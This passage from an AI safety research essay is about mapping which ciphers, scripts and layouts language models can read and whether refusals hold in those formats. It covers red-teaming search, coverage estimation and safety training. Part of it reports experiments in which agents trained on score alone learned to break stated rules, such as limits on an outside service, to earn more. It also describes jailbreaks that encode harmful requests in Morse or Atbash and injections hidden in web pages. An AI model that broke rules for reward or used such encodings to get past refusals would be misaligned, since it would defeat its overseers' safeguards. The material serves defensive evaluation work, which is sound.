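$$\mu = k_*^{\top}\left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y, \qquad v = k_{**} - k_*^{\top}\left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} k_*$$

The vector y lists the scores measured so far, each minus the score expected before testing, and μ is on the same scale. K holds the covariances between the tested skills, k₍*₎ holds those between the tested skills and the new one, k₍**₎ is the variance of the new skill's score before any testing, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

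Suppose the evaluator expects a model to read 50% of texts in any given format, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The evaluator then tests one skill, the Caesar cipher, and the model reads 99% of the texts. If the measurement has no noise, the prediction for a neighbouring skill whose correlation with Caesar is 0.8 rises to 50 + 0.8 × 49, or about 89%, and the standard deviation falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 12 points. For a distant skill with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 55% and the standard deviation stays at almost 20 points.

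The researchers compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next. The first picks the skill with the highest variance, here the distant one. The second picks the skill whose result would most reduce the variance across all the untested skills, so it favours a skill with many untested neighbours over an isolated one.

The formula for v doesn't include the measured scores, so a surprising result doesn't lead to more tests of nearby skills as long as the covariances stay the same. Both rules are designed to map the whole area accurately. An evaluator who wants to follow up surprising results would need another rule.

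The experiment covered 78 mathematical skills and 8,529 tasks. The researchers set aside half the skills to check the predictions and chose which skills to test from the other half, starting with two at random. Both rules reduced the prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced the uncertainty faster. The experiment compared only these two rules, so it doesn't show how much either one improves on choosing skills at random.

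The tasks were mostly sound. The researchers checked 180 of them by hand, and of the 159 that the automated check had approved, only one had a wrong solution. They also found that many tasks for the same skill were too similar.

The assumption that similar skills have similar scores is the weak point for formats. Descriptions of the Caesar and Vigenère ciphers would probably be close together on the map, since both shift letters along the alphabet, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read only 3% of Vigenère texts. A prediction of 89%, as in the example, would have been wrong by about seven standard deviations. Underestimating a skill would be worse for safety. Bacon's cipher and Morse code both spell out letters with two symbols, but the same model could read Morse and not Bacon, so an evaluator who tested Bacon first might have skipped Morse.

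*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier models' results rather than relying only on descriptions. If earlier models tended to get the same two questions right or wrong together, a new model's result on one helps predict its result on the other. With this information, the method needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to estimate a model's overall score to within one percentage point.

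The method can also search for failures. It picks questions that the model will probably get wrong but whose outcome is still uncertain, and a second model writes new questions with the same kind of difficulty. One version assigns each new question a topic to keep the questions from becoming copies of one another. On school mathematics, that version found failures in 31.3% of attempts, against 7.3% for unguided question writing. On questions that require unstated reasoning steps, it found fewer failures than unguided writing (26.0% against 30.3%), though the failures were more varied.

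However, using unsuitable earlier models increased the estimation error by up to 100 times, so the method groups models by their past results and makes no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar ones. New skills are a difficult case for this method because the earlier models lack them. For example, GPT-4o's low score on Atbash would have been a poor guide to o4-mini's.

### Quality-diversity search

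A search that only tries to raise its best score tends to produce many versions of the same success. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example of each of many kinds. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The researcher chooses a few descriptors, which are features that sort items into kinds, and uses them as the axes of a grid. Each cell of the grid stores one item. The algorithm puts some starting items in the grid and then repeats four steps:

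1. Pick an item from the grid.
2. Change it to make a new item.
3. Work out which cell the new item belongs in, and score it.
4. Store the new item if that cell is empty or its current item has a lower score.

The loop compares a new item only with the item already in its cell, so a low-scoring item can stay and later become the starting point for a better one in another cell. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses this loop to create varied, hard but solvable problems for training models.

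*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red teaming. Its grid had ten kinds of harm on one axis and ten styles of request on the other, and the search ran for 2,000 rounds. The researchers chose the destination cell before changing a request and favoured cells with weak results, so that the model rewriting the requests couldn't skip whole categories. A judge model compared two replies at a time, because scores on a fixed scale can reach the maximum, after which they can't show further improvement. The search filled all 100 cells, but the researchers had chosen the harms and styles beforehand.

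More recently, researchers have trained models to write the requests. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained several specialised generators and reported 27.63% better coverage of their grid than earlier methods. They argue that differences in wording or embeddings are a poor measure of variety. That seems true of formats too. Two sentences about different subjects have very different embeddings, but they test the same reading skill if both are in Morse code.

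The share of a grid that a search fills does not measure a model's safety. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) ran MAP-Elites on three models, using a grid of 625 cells and 15,000 queries for each, and filled 63%, 36% and 72% of the cells. The model with 72% coverage had no cell above the study's threshold for failure. On the model with 36% coverage, a rival method filled 395 cells to MAP-Elites' 227 but found half as many failing cells.

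The percentage also depends on how many cells a search could fill. Mitra's search filled 36 of 216 cells and stopped making progress after about 20 generations. One of its axes was the length of the request, which may largely follow from the other two, so many of the empty cells may have been impossible to reach.

A search that tries almost every cell in a grid can still miss a serious failure. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument, but its reasoning applies to any grid. Shihab and Afrin count separately the cells that a search has tried, the cells where it has found a failure, and the cells where a repair is known to hold. In a simulation with 576 cells, they repaired every cell that the search had tried. When the search had tried 96% of the cells, the worst remaining failure was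 still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start.

They also prove that no coverage figure below 100% can, by itself, bound the severity of the worst untested cell. A bound would require knowing how far any possible case is from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance. The gap between the Caesar and Vigenère ciphers suggests that decoding ability, at least, can change very quickly from one format to another.

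### A search for readable layouts

Suppose an evaluator wants to find unusual layouts that a model can read. Each item in the search is a short program that rearranges a sentence. One such program writes "the museum shop sells small blue kites today" down two columns:

```
the      small
museum   blue
shop     kites
sells    today
```

The subject has to return the original sentence. The grid has 16 cells, one for each combination of four reading orders (rows, columns, alternating directions, and spirals) and four kinds of marking (none, filler symbols, table borders, and labels). A layout's score is the share of 50 new harmless sentences that the subject reads correctly. A search might begin like this (the numbers are invented).

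| Proposed layout | Cell | Read correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rows | Rows, no marking | 100% | Starting item |
| Two columns | Columns, no marking | 82% | Stored, because the cell was empty |
| Two columns with wider gaps | Columns, no marking | 90% | Replaces the previous layout |
| Two columns, the second running upwards | Alternating, no marking | 34% | Stored, because the cell was empty |
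| One column | Columns, no marking | 100% | Rejected |
| Two columns with borders | Columns, table borders | 88% | Stored, because the cell was empty |

The evaluator rejects the single column because reading it row by row also gives the right sentence, so it doesn't test column reading. Without this rule, the search would fill the cell with the easiest layout. The improvement from 82% to 90% is four sentences out of 50 and could easily be luck. Since the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores, the evaluator should retest the stored layouts on new sentences.

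Four of the 16 cells now contain a layout, so coverage is 25%. If the proposer produces more layouts than the evaluator can test, a Gaussian process could help choose among them. The proposer may also produce a layout that fits no cell, such as a crossword. An extra cell would keep the search from discarding such layouts, and the evaluator could add a new reading order to the grid once that cell held several similar ones.

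The evaluator should also try the usual elicitation methods on the layout where the model scored 34%, since 34% may understate how well it can read that layout.

### Blind spots of the proposer and the judge

If a proposer and a subject make the same mistakes, a search can miss them. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the model that wrote them, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered eight incorrectly. On five of those eight, the subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same wrong answer, so the search would have scored those answers as correct. Eight questions are too few to estimate reliably how often models share mistakes, and two models from the same company may share more than most pairs of models do.

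Reading tasks largely avoid this problem. The program that rearranges a sentence already has the original, so the evaluator needs neither an answer from the proposer nor a judge. The proposer only has to write a program that produces the layout and doesn't need to be able to read it, so the search can reveal reading skills that the proposer lacks.

The search can still only test formats that the proposer generates. Lu and colleagues repeated a shorter search three times with different random seeds and got a similar spread of tasks each time. They interpret this as a stable signature of the subject's capabilities, but a proposer that repeatedly generates the same topics would produce the same pattern. They recommend using several proposers, and Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a panel of models for writing and checking tasks. That should help, as the change to Sonnet did, although models trained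 on much the same web text may miss the same obscure formats. The novelty filter should also use more than one model, because GPT-4o classified tasks as new or not regardless of which model proposed them.

When a search does need a judge, it magnifies the judge's errors because it keeps the replies the judge scores highest. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of replies, and a search makes 20 attempts in each of 100 cells. The chance of at least one false report in a given cell is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so around 18 cells could contain a falsely reported failure.

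Real judges are often less accurate than that. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the two models that classified replies as safe or unsafe agreed with people on 81% and 78% of a sample, while people agreed with each other on 83%. Mitra detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and estimated that this misclassified about 12% of replies. In Munshi and colleagues' study, every search method reached a maximum score of exactly 0.50 on the model with no failures, which was also the threshold for failure. That may come from how the judges scored refusals. The average score was 0.47, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the result for many cells.

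### From a readable format to a safety failure

A model that can read text in columns may or may not refuse harmful requests written that way. The searches for skills described above did not measure refusal, and the red-teaming searches looked for harmful replies without mapping what the models could read. A cell with no harmful replies could therefore mean that the model refused the requests or misread them. None of these searches both invented formats and measured the harm gap in them.

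An evaluator could first use harmless text to search for readable formats, then test refusals only in the formats found. The refusal tests need matched harmless requests and a scaffold condition, as they would for a format from a hand-written list. The threshold for "readable" also needs to be lower than the 60% that Lu and colleagues used to record a success. The model in the example fell below 60% on the layout with the upward column, but it would still understand about a third of the harmful requests written in that layout.

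## Building the map and estimating what it misses

A red team that has found some readable formats still has to decide which to test for refusal, how thoroughly to test, and what to say about formats nobody tried. The procedure proposed below combines the methods described so far. No published study seems to have run it from start to finish.

1. List candidate formats. They can come from people with different backgrounds, several proposer models, catalogues such as Unicode's list of scripts, and the formats that users already send.
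2. Screen decoding ability on harmless sentences, and try the usual elicitation methods wherever the score is low.
3. Measure the harm gap, with a scaffold condition, in every format the model can at least partly read.
4. Rank the formats by how well the model reads them and how much of the plain-text harm gap disappears.
5. Test a sample of combinations, such as a rare script inside a table.
6. Repeat all of this for each new model, including the formats that earlier models could not read.

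The first step limits every later step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the model's access to tools can change which risks the team covers. The team should therefore record who or what suggested each format. It should also fix the list before the refusal tests begin, so that nobody can drop a format because its results look bad.

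### Counting the cost

Suppose the model can read 40 formats. Each one needs harmful and harmless requests, both in the format itself and in the scaffold condition. One set of plain requests can serve as the comparison for all 40. With 100 requests in each set, the total is

$$40 \times 2 \times 2 \times 100 + 200 = 16{,}200$$

queries. Sending each request three times, to catch replies that vary, raises this to 48,600. If every format could share the same surrounding instructions, one scaffold condition would be enough and the total would fall to 8,400. Usually the instructions name the format, so each format needs its own.

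A program can easily send 16,200 queries, but people need far longer to check the labels. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 1,836 altered requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the altered one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them. In the rest, the alteration had removed the harmful intent or the model had not really complied. A red team should expect to read every flagged reply and a sample of the unflagged ones, because reviewing only flagged cases cannot reveal failures the classifiers missed.

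Chance errors are also more likely in a map than in a single test. If the team calculates a 95% interval for each of 40 harm gaps, about two of the intervals will miss the true value. The formats that seem to have lost the most are the most likely to have losses exaggerated by chance, so the team should retest them with new requests before acting on the ranking.

The 4,000 harmful requests in the 40 formats are also the same 100 requests repeated, and a request that gets past refusal in one format may well do so in others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting an effective sample size to allow for this kind of clustering. If each group contains m related replies with a correlation of ρ, then

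$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With m = 40 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,000 replies give about as much information as 816 independent ones. This reduction affects claims about the map as a whole, but a claim about one format still rests on all 100 requests.

### Ranking the formats

A simple way to rank formats is to multiply decoding ability by the lost harm gap, which is the harm gap in plain text minus the harm gap in the format. The numbers in the table are invented.

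| | Decoding ability | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Δ | Lost gap | Decoding × lost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | | |
| Format A | 96% | 94% | 54% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Format B | 90% | 55% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Format C | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Format A comes first, although the model refuses nearly as many harmful requests there as in plain text. The lost gap has two parts, the fall in refusals of harmful requests and the rise in refusals of harmless ones:

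$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{format}} = (h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{format}}) + (b_{\text{format}} - b_{\text{plain}})$$

Here h is the refusal rate on harmful requests and b is the refusal rate on harmless ones. For format A the two parts are 0.01 and 0.49, so the problem is almost entirely over-refusal. For format B they are 0.40 and 0. A team that worries mainly about the model helping with harmful requests should multiply decoding ability by the first part alone, which gives 0.01 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.21 for C.

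Format C has lost the most refusals, but the model reads only 30% of the test sentences in it, so many of the replies that weren't refusals are probably confused. It is a good format to retest first on the next model, which may read it much better.

### Testing combinations

Forty formats make 780 pairs, even ignoring which format goes inside the other. Testing every pair as thoroughly as the single formats would take 312,000 queries. Software engineers have long faced this problem with programs that have many settings. They usually use combinatorial testing, which picks a small set of tests that together include every pair of settings.

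*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The tool generates harmful requests from 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which make 420 combinations. For larger grids, the paper suggests covering only the pairs or triples of features. This grid has 184 pairs, each matching a category with a style, a category with a technique, or a style with a technique. Every request contains three of these pairs, and 84 well-chosen requests can cover them all.

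If a particular category and style together reliably cause a failure, those 84 requests will reveal it. If the failure also needs a particular persuasion technique, the requests have only a one in five chance of including the right combination. A red team could do the same with languages, encodings and layouts. Adding some random combinations of three features would be sensible, because nobody knows how often a failure depends on all three.

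### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is a share of a stated set, so it can be high for one set and low for another. A test could cover all 420 combinations in *ASTRAL* without including any requests in Base64 or Deseret, because the six styles are variations on ordinary writing, such as slang and misspellings. Ugarte and colleagues point out that the grid could be extended, for example by adding languages.

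The number of test cases is a poor guide to coverage. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells, then places three well-known benchmarks in it. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, InjecAgent 1,054 cases and AgentDojo 629. Together they cover six of the 24 cells, with no overlap. All 18 of HarmBench's attack methods share the target of getting past safety training. Developers may have private tests for the other cells, so the count of six applies only to these public benchmarks.

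Another approach is to measure coverage inside the model. For small neural networks, researchers have counted how many artificial neurons a set of tests activates. This works badly for language models, partly because almost any change of wording activates different neurons, even if the change has nothing to do with safety. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures coverage along a few directions in the model's activations. To find these directions, the researchers run a small set of harmful requests through the model and see where the activations vary most. Each new request then gets a score for each direction, calculated in much the same way as the harmfulness score. Six measures show how much of the range of scores, and of combinations of scores, a test set covers. The researchers designed them so that near-duplicates and harmless requests add little coverage, while requests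 likely to get past refusal add a lot. In their experiments, the measures behaved this way and the neuron counts did not.

These properties are useful for pruning a large set of plain-text requests, but they could make the method less suitable for mapping formats. A request has the same meaning in English and in Morse code, so a measure that ignores rewording might treat the Morse version as a duplicate. If a model fails to recognise the harm in an encoded request, its activations may also resemble those for a harmless one, so the request would add little measured coverage even though it is the kind the team is looking for. The team could still use the method within one format at a time, which would avoid the first problem.

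Moshood and colleagues started by collecting 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the developers' own documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anyone with access to the models could test 29 of them by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. A public benchmark, SORRY-Bench, had at least one relevant request for 17 of the 29.

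A failure to refuse would count against nine of those 17 claims, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine. Both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests, so the unaltered benchmark would have made them look much better. Some of the matches between failures and claims are debatable. For example, one claim came from a report on a question-answering test of bias, and the researchers counted it as contradicted when Claude listed slurs when asked for them.

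This kind of coverage measures how much of a developer's account has been checked. It can't reveal a format the developer never thought about, unless the documentation includes a general claim, such as that the model refuses harmful requests in any language.

### Software testing as species discovery

All of these figures need a known total. Nobody knows how many formats a model can read, so a red team has to estimate the total from what it has found. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed.

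*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. The rare species found so far carry most of the information about the ones still missing. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find, but if nearly all have turned up dozens of times, there are probably few left.

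Suppose a red team asks a proposer model for a format 500 times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same prompt, and tests whether the subject can read it. The 500 samples reveal 60 reading skills, of which 12 appear once and five appear twice. (The numbers are invented.) The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample shows a new skill is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{500} = 2.4\%$$

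where f₁ is the number of skills seen once and n is the number of samples. To see why this works, imagine shuffling the samples and looking at the last one. It would show something new only if its skill appeared nowhere else, which is true of 12 samples in 500. I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

A second formula, called Chao1, estimates how many skills are missing. If every rare skill turns up λ times on average, the numbers of skills seen zero times, once and twice should be roughly in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number never seen can then be worked out from the other two:

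$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = \frac{12^2}{2 \times 5} = 14.4$$

Chao1 is a lower bound because the true number of skills tends to be higher if some rare skills are much rarer than others. By this estimate, there are at least 74 skills, and the team has found at most 81% of them. A related formula predicts that another 500 samples would reveal about eight more.

The team could correctly say that 97.6% of new samples will show nothing new while about a fifth of the skills are still missing, because the missing skills rarely come up. The two results are easy to confuse, since the first makes the map sound nearly complete.

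With so few samples, the estimates are also rough. If three skills instead of five had appeared twice, Chao1 would give 24 missing skills, and if eight had, it would give nine. Fuzzers have much more data. In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library in 12 hours and found 4,944 paths. It had seen 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths.

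Yet a full week of fuzzing found only 5,392 paths, and by then the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. A lower bound of this kind holds on average and for independent samples, so a single estimate can be too high even with millions of observations.

### Estimating what language models know but have not said

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many theorems and diseases nine language models could name. For theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20. They checked the answers against reference sources, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many queries.

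GPT-3.5's output included more theorems than GPT-4o's, 868 against 702. But more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 against 1,064.

The researchers checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained, and the predictions were close. However, this check extended the observed data by a factor of three at most, while the main estimates extend it by a factor of 100. Some results are also inconsistent, such as DeepSeek-V3's estimated total of 241 for theorems but only 203 for a broader set of mathematical ideas that includes theorems. The main estimates therefore seem much less reliable than the shorter-range predictions.

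The estimated total also rose with clearer instructions, requests for longer lists, and more random sampling. So the method estimates what a model would eventually output with one prompt and one set of sampling settings, not all of its knowledge. For a map of formats, it would estimate how many formats one proposer would eventually suggest with one prompt.

Li and colleagues limit their claims to knowledge that can be counted and checked, and they note that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. Reading skills are easier to check, because a program can score the decoded text, but harder to count. Before it starts counting, the team has to settle rules such as whether a Caesar cipher with a shift of three is the same skill as one with a shift of four. If it counts them separately, it will have more skills seen once and a higher estimate of what is missing.

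One sample can also reveal several skills. A Deseret sentence in a two-column table might be the first evidence both that the model can read Deseret and that it can follow that layout. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how badly this can distort the Good–Turing estimate. In their hypothetical program, the hundredth test reaches a long chain of new code, and the number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability of finding something new becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

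The corrected method counts the samples that contain something seen only once, instead of counting the things themselves. That gives 3 in 100. If the red team's 12 single sightings came from only seven samples, its estimate would fall from 2.4% to 1.4%. On real programs, the corrected method's typical error was about a fifth of the usual method's.

### Why the estimates can fail

The formulas assume that the samples are independent and that each skill's chance of appearing stays the same. The searches in the previous section deliberately break both assumptions. A novelty filter rejects repeats, so if a team counted only the accepted proposals, all 60 skills would appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 100%, and the version of Chao1 for cases where nothing appears twice would give 60 × 59 / 2, or 1,770 missing skills.

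A search that builds on its successes can also make the estimate too low. In the image-library test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours, and then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer first finds a "magic number", a code that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it. Similarly, a language model could fail on a whole family of scripts until someone names the script in the prompt, and then read most of them.

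Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed estimators for searches in which the chance of finding a given bug rises over time. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that existing estimators tend to give results that are too low when feedback guides the search. It is still unknown whether this problem fades by itself. They published a plan to test a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once as many things have appeared exactly once as exactly twice. The red team in the example would not have reached that point, since 12 things had appeared once and five had appeared twice.

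The safest course is probably to use an adaptive search to find as many formats as possible, and a separate set of samples, drawn from a fixed prompt with no memory of earlier results, to estimate what is missing.

Even a good estimate describes what the proposer is likely to suggest, which may be very different from what an attacker would try. A format that appears once in 10,000 proposals barely affects the 2.4%, but an attacker who knows about it can use it every time. Rare formats may also be more dangerous, because safety training is less likely to have included them. A format that the proposer would never suggest affects neither estimate.

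Böhme argues that for software, the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, because any remaining bug must lie on an unseen path. This holds only if the program does the same thing each time it gets the same input. It doesn't carry over to refusal, because a model may refuse 100 harmful requests in Morse code and answer the next one, so failures can occur in formats already on the map. The 2.4% is therefore an estimate of undiscovered reading skills, not an upper limit on harmful answers.

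The estimate applies to one model with one reasoning budget. A new model may read formats that the old one could not, and its new skills may not resemble the ones the team expected. The old list is still a good place to start. Screening 100 candidate formats with 50 harmless sentences each takes only 5,000 queries, and the team can then concentrate on formats where reading has improved. The team still has to repeat the refusal tests in the other readable formats, because safety training may have changed too.

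### What a nearly complete map can guarantee

Suppose the team has found 40 readable formats but tested only 36, and the model gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests in each. For a single format, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3%. To be 95% confident about all 36 formats at once, the team has to allow for a rate of up to 6.4% in each. These limits apply to requests like the ones tested and assume the labels are right.

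Shihab and Afrin's work on grids of failures shows what follows for the whole map. Shihab and Afrin prove that if a share ρ of the cells have a failure level of at most ε, and the rest have a level of at most U, then

$$\text{average failure level} \leq \rho\,\varepsilon + (1 - \rho)\,U$$

Here ρ is 0.9 and ε is 6.4%. The team knows nothing about the four untested formats, so it has to set U to 100%, and the average could be as high as 16%. The team can also conclude that at most 10% of the formats have a rate above 6.4%, but it has no useful limit for the worst format, where the model might answer every harmful request.

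In the researchers' simulation, the worst remaining failure did not change as coverage rose from 55% to 82%. At 99.8% coverage, it was still 15% as severe as the worst failure at the start. The average is not very reassuring either, because it weights every format equally, while an attacker can choose the worst one.

Their limit on the worst case is ε + Lr, where r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that the failure level can change per unit of distance. With ε = 6.4%, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the limit would be about 26%. Nobody has a measure of distance between formats for which L is known, so red teams can't use this result yet.

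More requests would lower the limit for each tested format, but the number needed rises quickly. Kaur calculates that ruling out a harmful-answer rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 requests without a failure. For 40 formats, that is nearly 120,000 harmful requests, not counting controls.

Skilled attackers may provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts, but only if the team counts the attempts correctly. An expert who sends 100 requests, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. To interpret a failed campaign, the team needs to know how often the same method succeeds against a model with a known weakness and against a sound one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, those rates are 90% and 10%, and a single failed campaign divides the odds of a weakness by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than that.

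Only testing will help with the four untested formats. Until then, the team should publish the formats' names next to the 90% coverage figure, because a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the missing formats are obscure alphabets or something users paste in every day.

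## Extending safety training to the formats found

The gaps on a map of formats need different repairs. In the previous section's invented ranking, the model refused too few harmful requests in format B and too many harmless ones in format A. Training the model to refuse more often would improve its behavior in format B but worsen it in format A.

A developer has four main options: add examples in the format to safety training, train on broad combinations of tactics and formats, rewrite inputs as plain text before checking them, or use a guard model (a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or replies).

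### Adding examples in the format

The developer converts some harmful and harmless requests into format B, pairs the harmful ones with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers, and mixes these pairs into the training data. A program can convert thousands of requests into an encoding at almost no cost, but translating them into another language is more expensive because native speakers have to check the translations and the replies. If the model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the format, a few examples may be enough to adjust which ones it refuses.

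The harmless examples are essential because if every training example in Deseret ends in a refusal, the easiest rule for the model to learn is to refuse anything written in Deseret. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image formats. They suspect that over-refusal is worst in formats such as ciphers, which probably appear more often in safety training than in pretraining. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small guard model for Russian, include altered spellings of both harmful and harmless requests, so an odd spelling alone does not signal harm.

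Training on a few formats may not help with others, and it could make the model less safe in them. The evidence for harm comes from a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to resist injections. Some of the training injections came from fixed templates and others from an attacking model, which had mostly converged on two templates that worked. After training, injections from one unseen family succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

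That result only weakly supports a general warning. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped on average. The rise in one family could also be chance. Even if that family had made up all 420 attacked test cases, a 5-point difference between two independent sets of runs would not be statistically significant. The model also completed fewer tasks when it wasn't under attack (49.5%, down from 61.9%), but this drop is also uncertain because there were only 97 such tasks.

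### When safety training carries over

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on tasks where it could score higher by breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on its use of an outside service. One version learned from the score alone, while the other also lost points for any violation. Shen then tested both on 24 new tasks, with the rule in its original wording and paraphrased, and counted the violations that earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could.

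| Agent | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6 of 144 | 4 of 144 |
| Trained on the score alone | 68 of 144 | 67 of 144 |
| Trained with a penalty for violations | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 |

Rewording the rule made almost no difference. But the agent rarely broke the rule before training, so the penalty mostly kept it from learning to do so.

A larger change of setting had more effect. Shen tested the agents on another kind of task, in which the rules about evidence changed partway through. Shen described the same task as warehouse work, financial settlement, manufacturing or public services. The agent trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule in 46% of attempts in public services and 83% to 88% in the other three settings. It did better than the original agent in all four.

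Combinations were even harder for the penalised agent. On a larger set of these tasks, it finished safely in 89% of attempts, but in only 56% when permission to use an outside service also changed partway through. This happened even though its training had included limits on outside services.

All the rules were in plain English, and the experiment measured rule-following rather than refusal. It is good evidence that safety training need not depend on one wording when the model can read all the wordings well, but this may not apply to a script that the model only partly understands.

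### Training on combinations of tactics

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine tactics from earlier ones. They call these tactics "adversarial skills", which are different from the reading skills a model learns in pretraining.

Researchers used language models to extract 16,901 descriptions of tactics from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. One tactic is to present a request as academic work. The researchers then compressed the descriptions into a dictionary of about 397 primitives, or basic tactics.

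The compression relies on a method called dictionary learning. It turns each description into an embedding and looks for a small set of vectors from which it can approximately rebuild all the embeddings, using only a few vectors for each. He and colleagues, who apply the method to prompt injection, write the objective as

$$\min_{V,\,A}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - VA \rVert_F^2 + \alpha\,\lVert A \rVert_1$$

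The columns of X are the embeddings, the columns of V are the primitives, and A contains the weights for combining them. The first term penalises rebuilding the embeddings inaccurately, and the second penalises using many primitives. If the descriptions were of formats, a good dictionary could rebuild "Deseret in a two-column table" from "Deseret" and "columns" without a separate entry for the combination.

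To test their hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to explain later ones. Explaining an unseen tactic took five to seven of the dictionary's primitives on average. The quality of the explanations rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* applied several primitives at once to harmful requests and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B to resist the results. It reports that both models became more resistant to unseen attacks without a sharp rise in over-refusal. Resistance grew as the training covered more primitives, and complex attacks required training on deeper combinations. A developer who copies the method has to build the dictionary, generate the combinations and retrain the model, and should also include harmless requests in the same forms.

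Dabas and colleagues conclude that covering more tactics is key, and that more data alone is not enough. Another experiment by He and colleagues offers modest support. They rewarded their attacking model for using tactics that their dictionary explained poorly. Over five phases, the success rate of an unseen kind of attack against newly trained models fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The final rates are only 5 points apart, so most of the contrast comes from the different starting points.

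Teaching a model what to check may matter more than showing it more tactics. When He and colleagues also trained their model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's task, the success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, even though the training attacks were no more varied than before.

### Old tactics and new capabilities

The evidence that new attacks recombine old tactics has two weaknesses. First, 397 primitives can form about 80 billion sets of five, so the dictionary might be able to describe almost anything. Testing how well it explains tactics from an unrelated activity, such as chess, would be a useful control. Second, the later attacks came from only about three months of papers, which left little time for models to gain new abilities.

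Wei and colleagues, by contrast, expected new abilities to create new weaknesses. Atbash, a cipher that OpenAI's models learned to read only recently, is a useful test case. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in Morse code may still miss the harm in a request written in Atbash, even though a dictionary of tactics would explain Atbash well as one more way to disguise a request.

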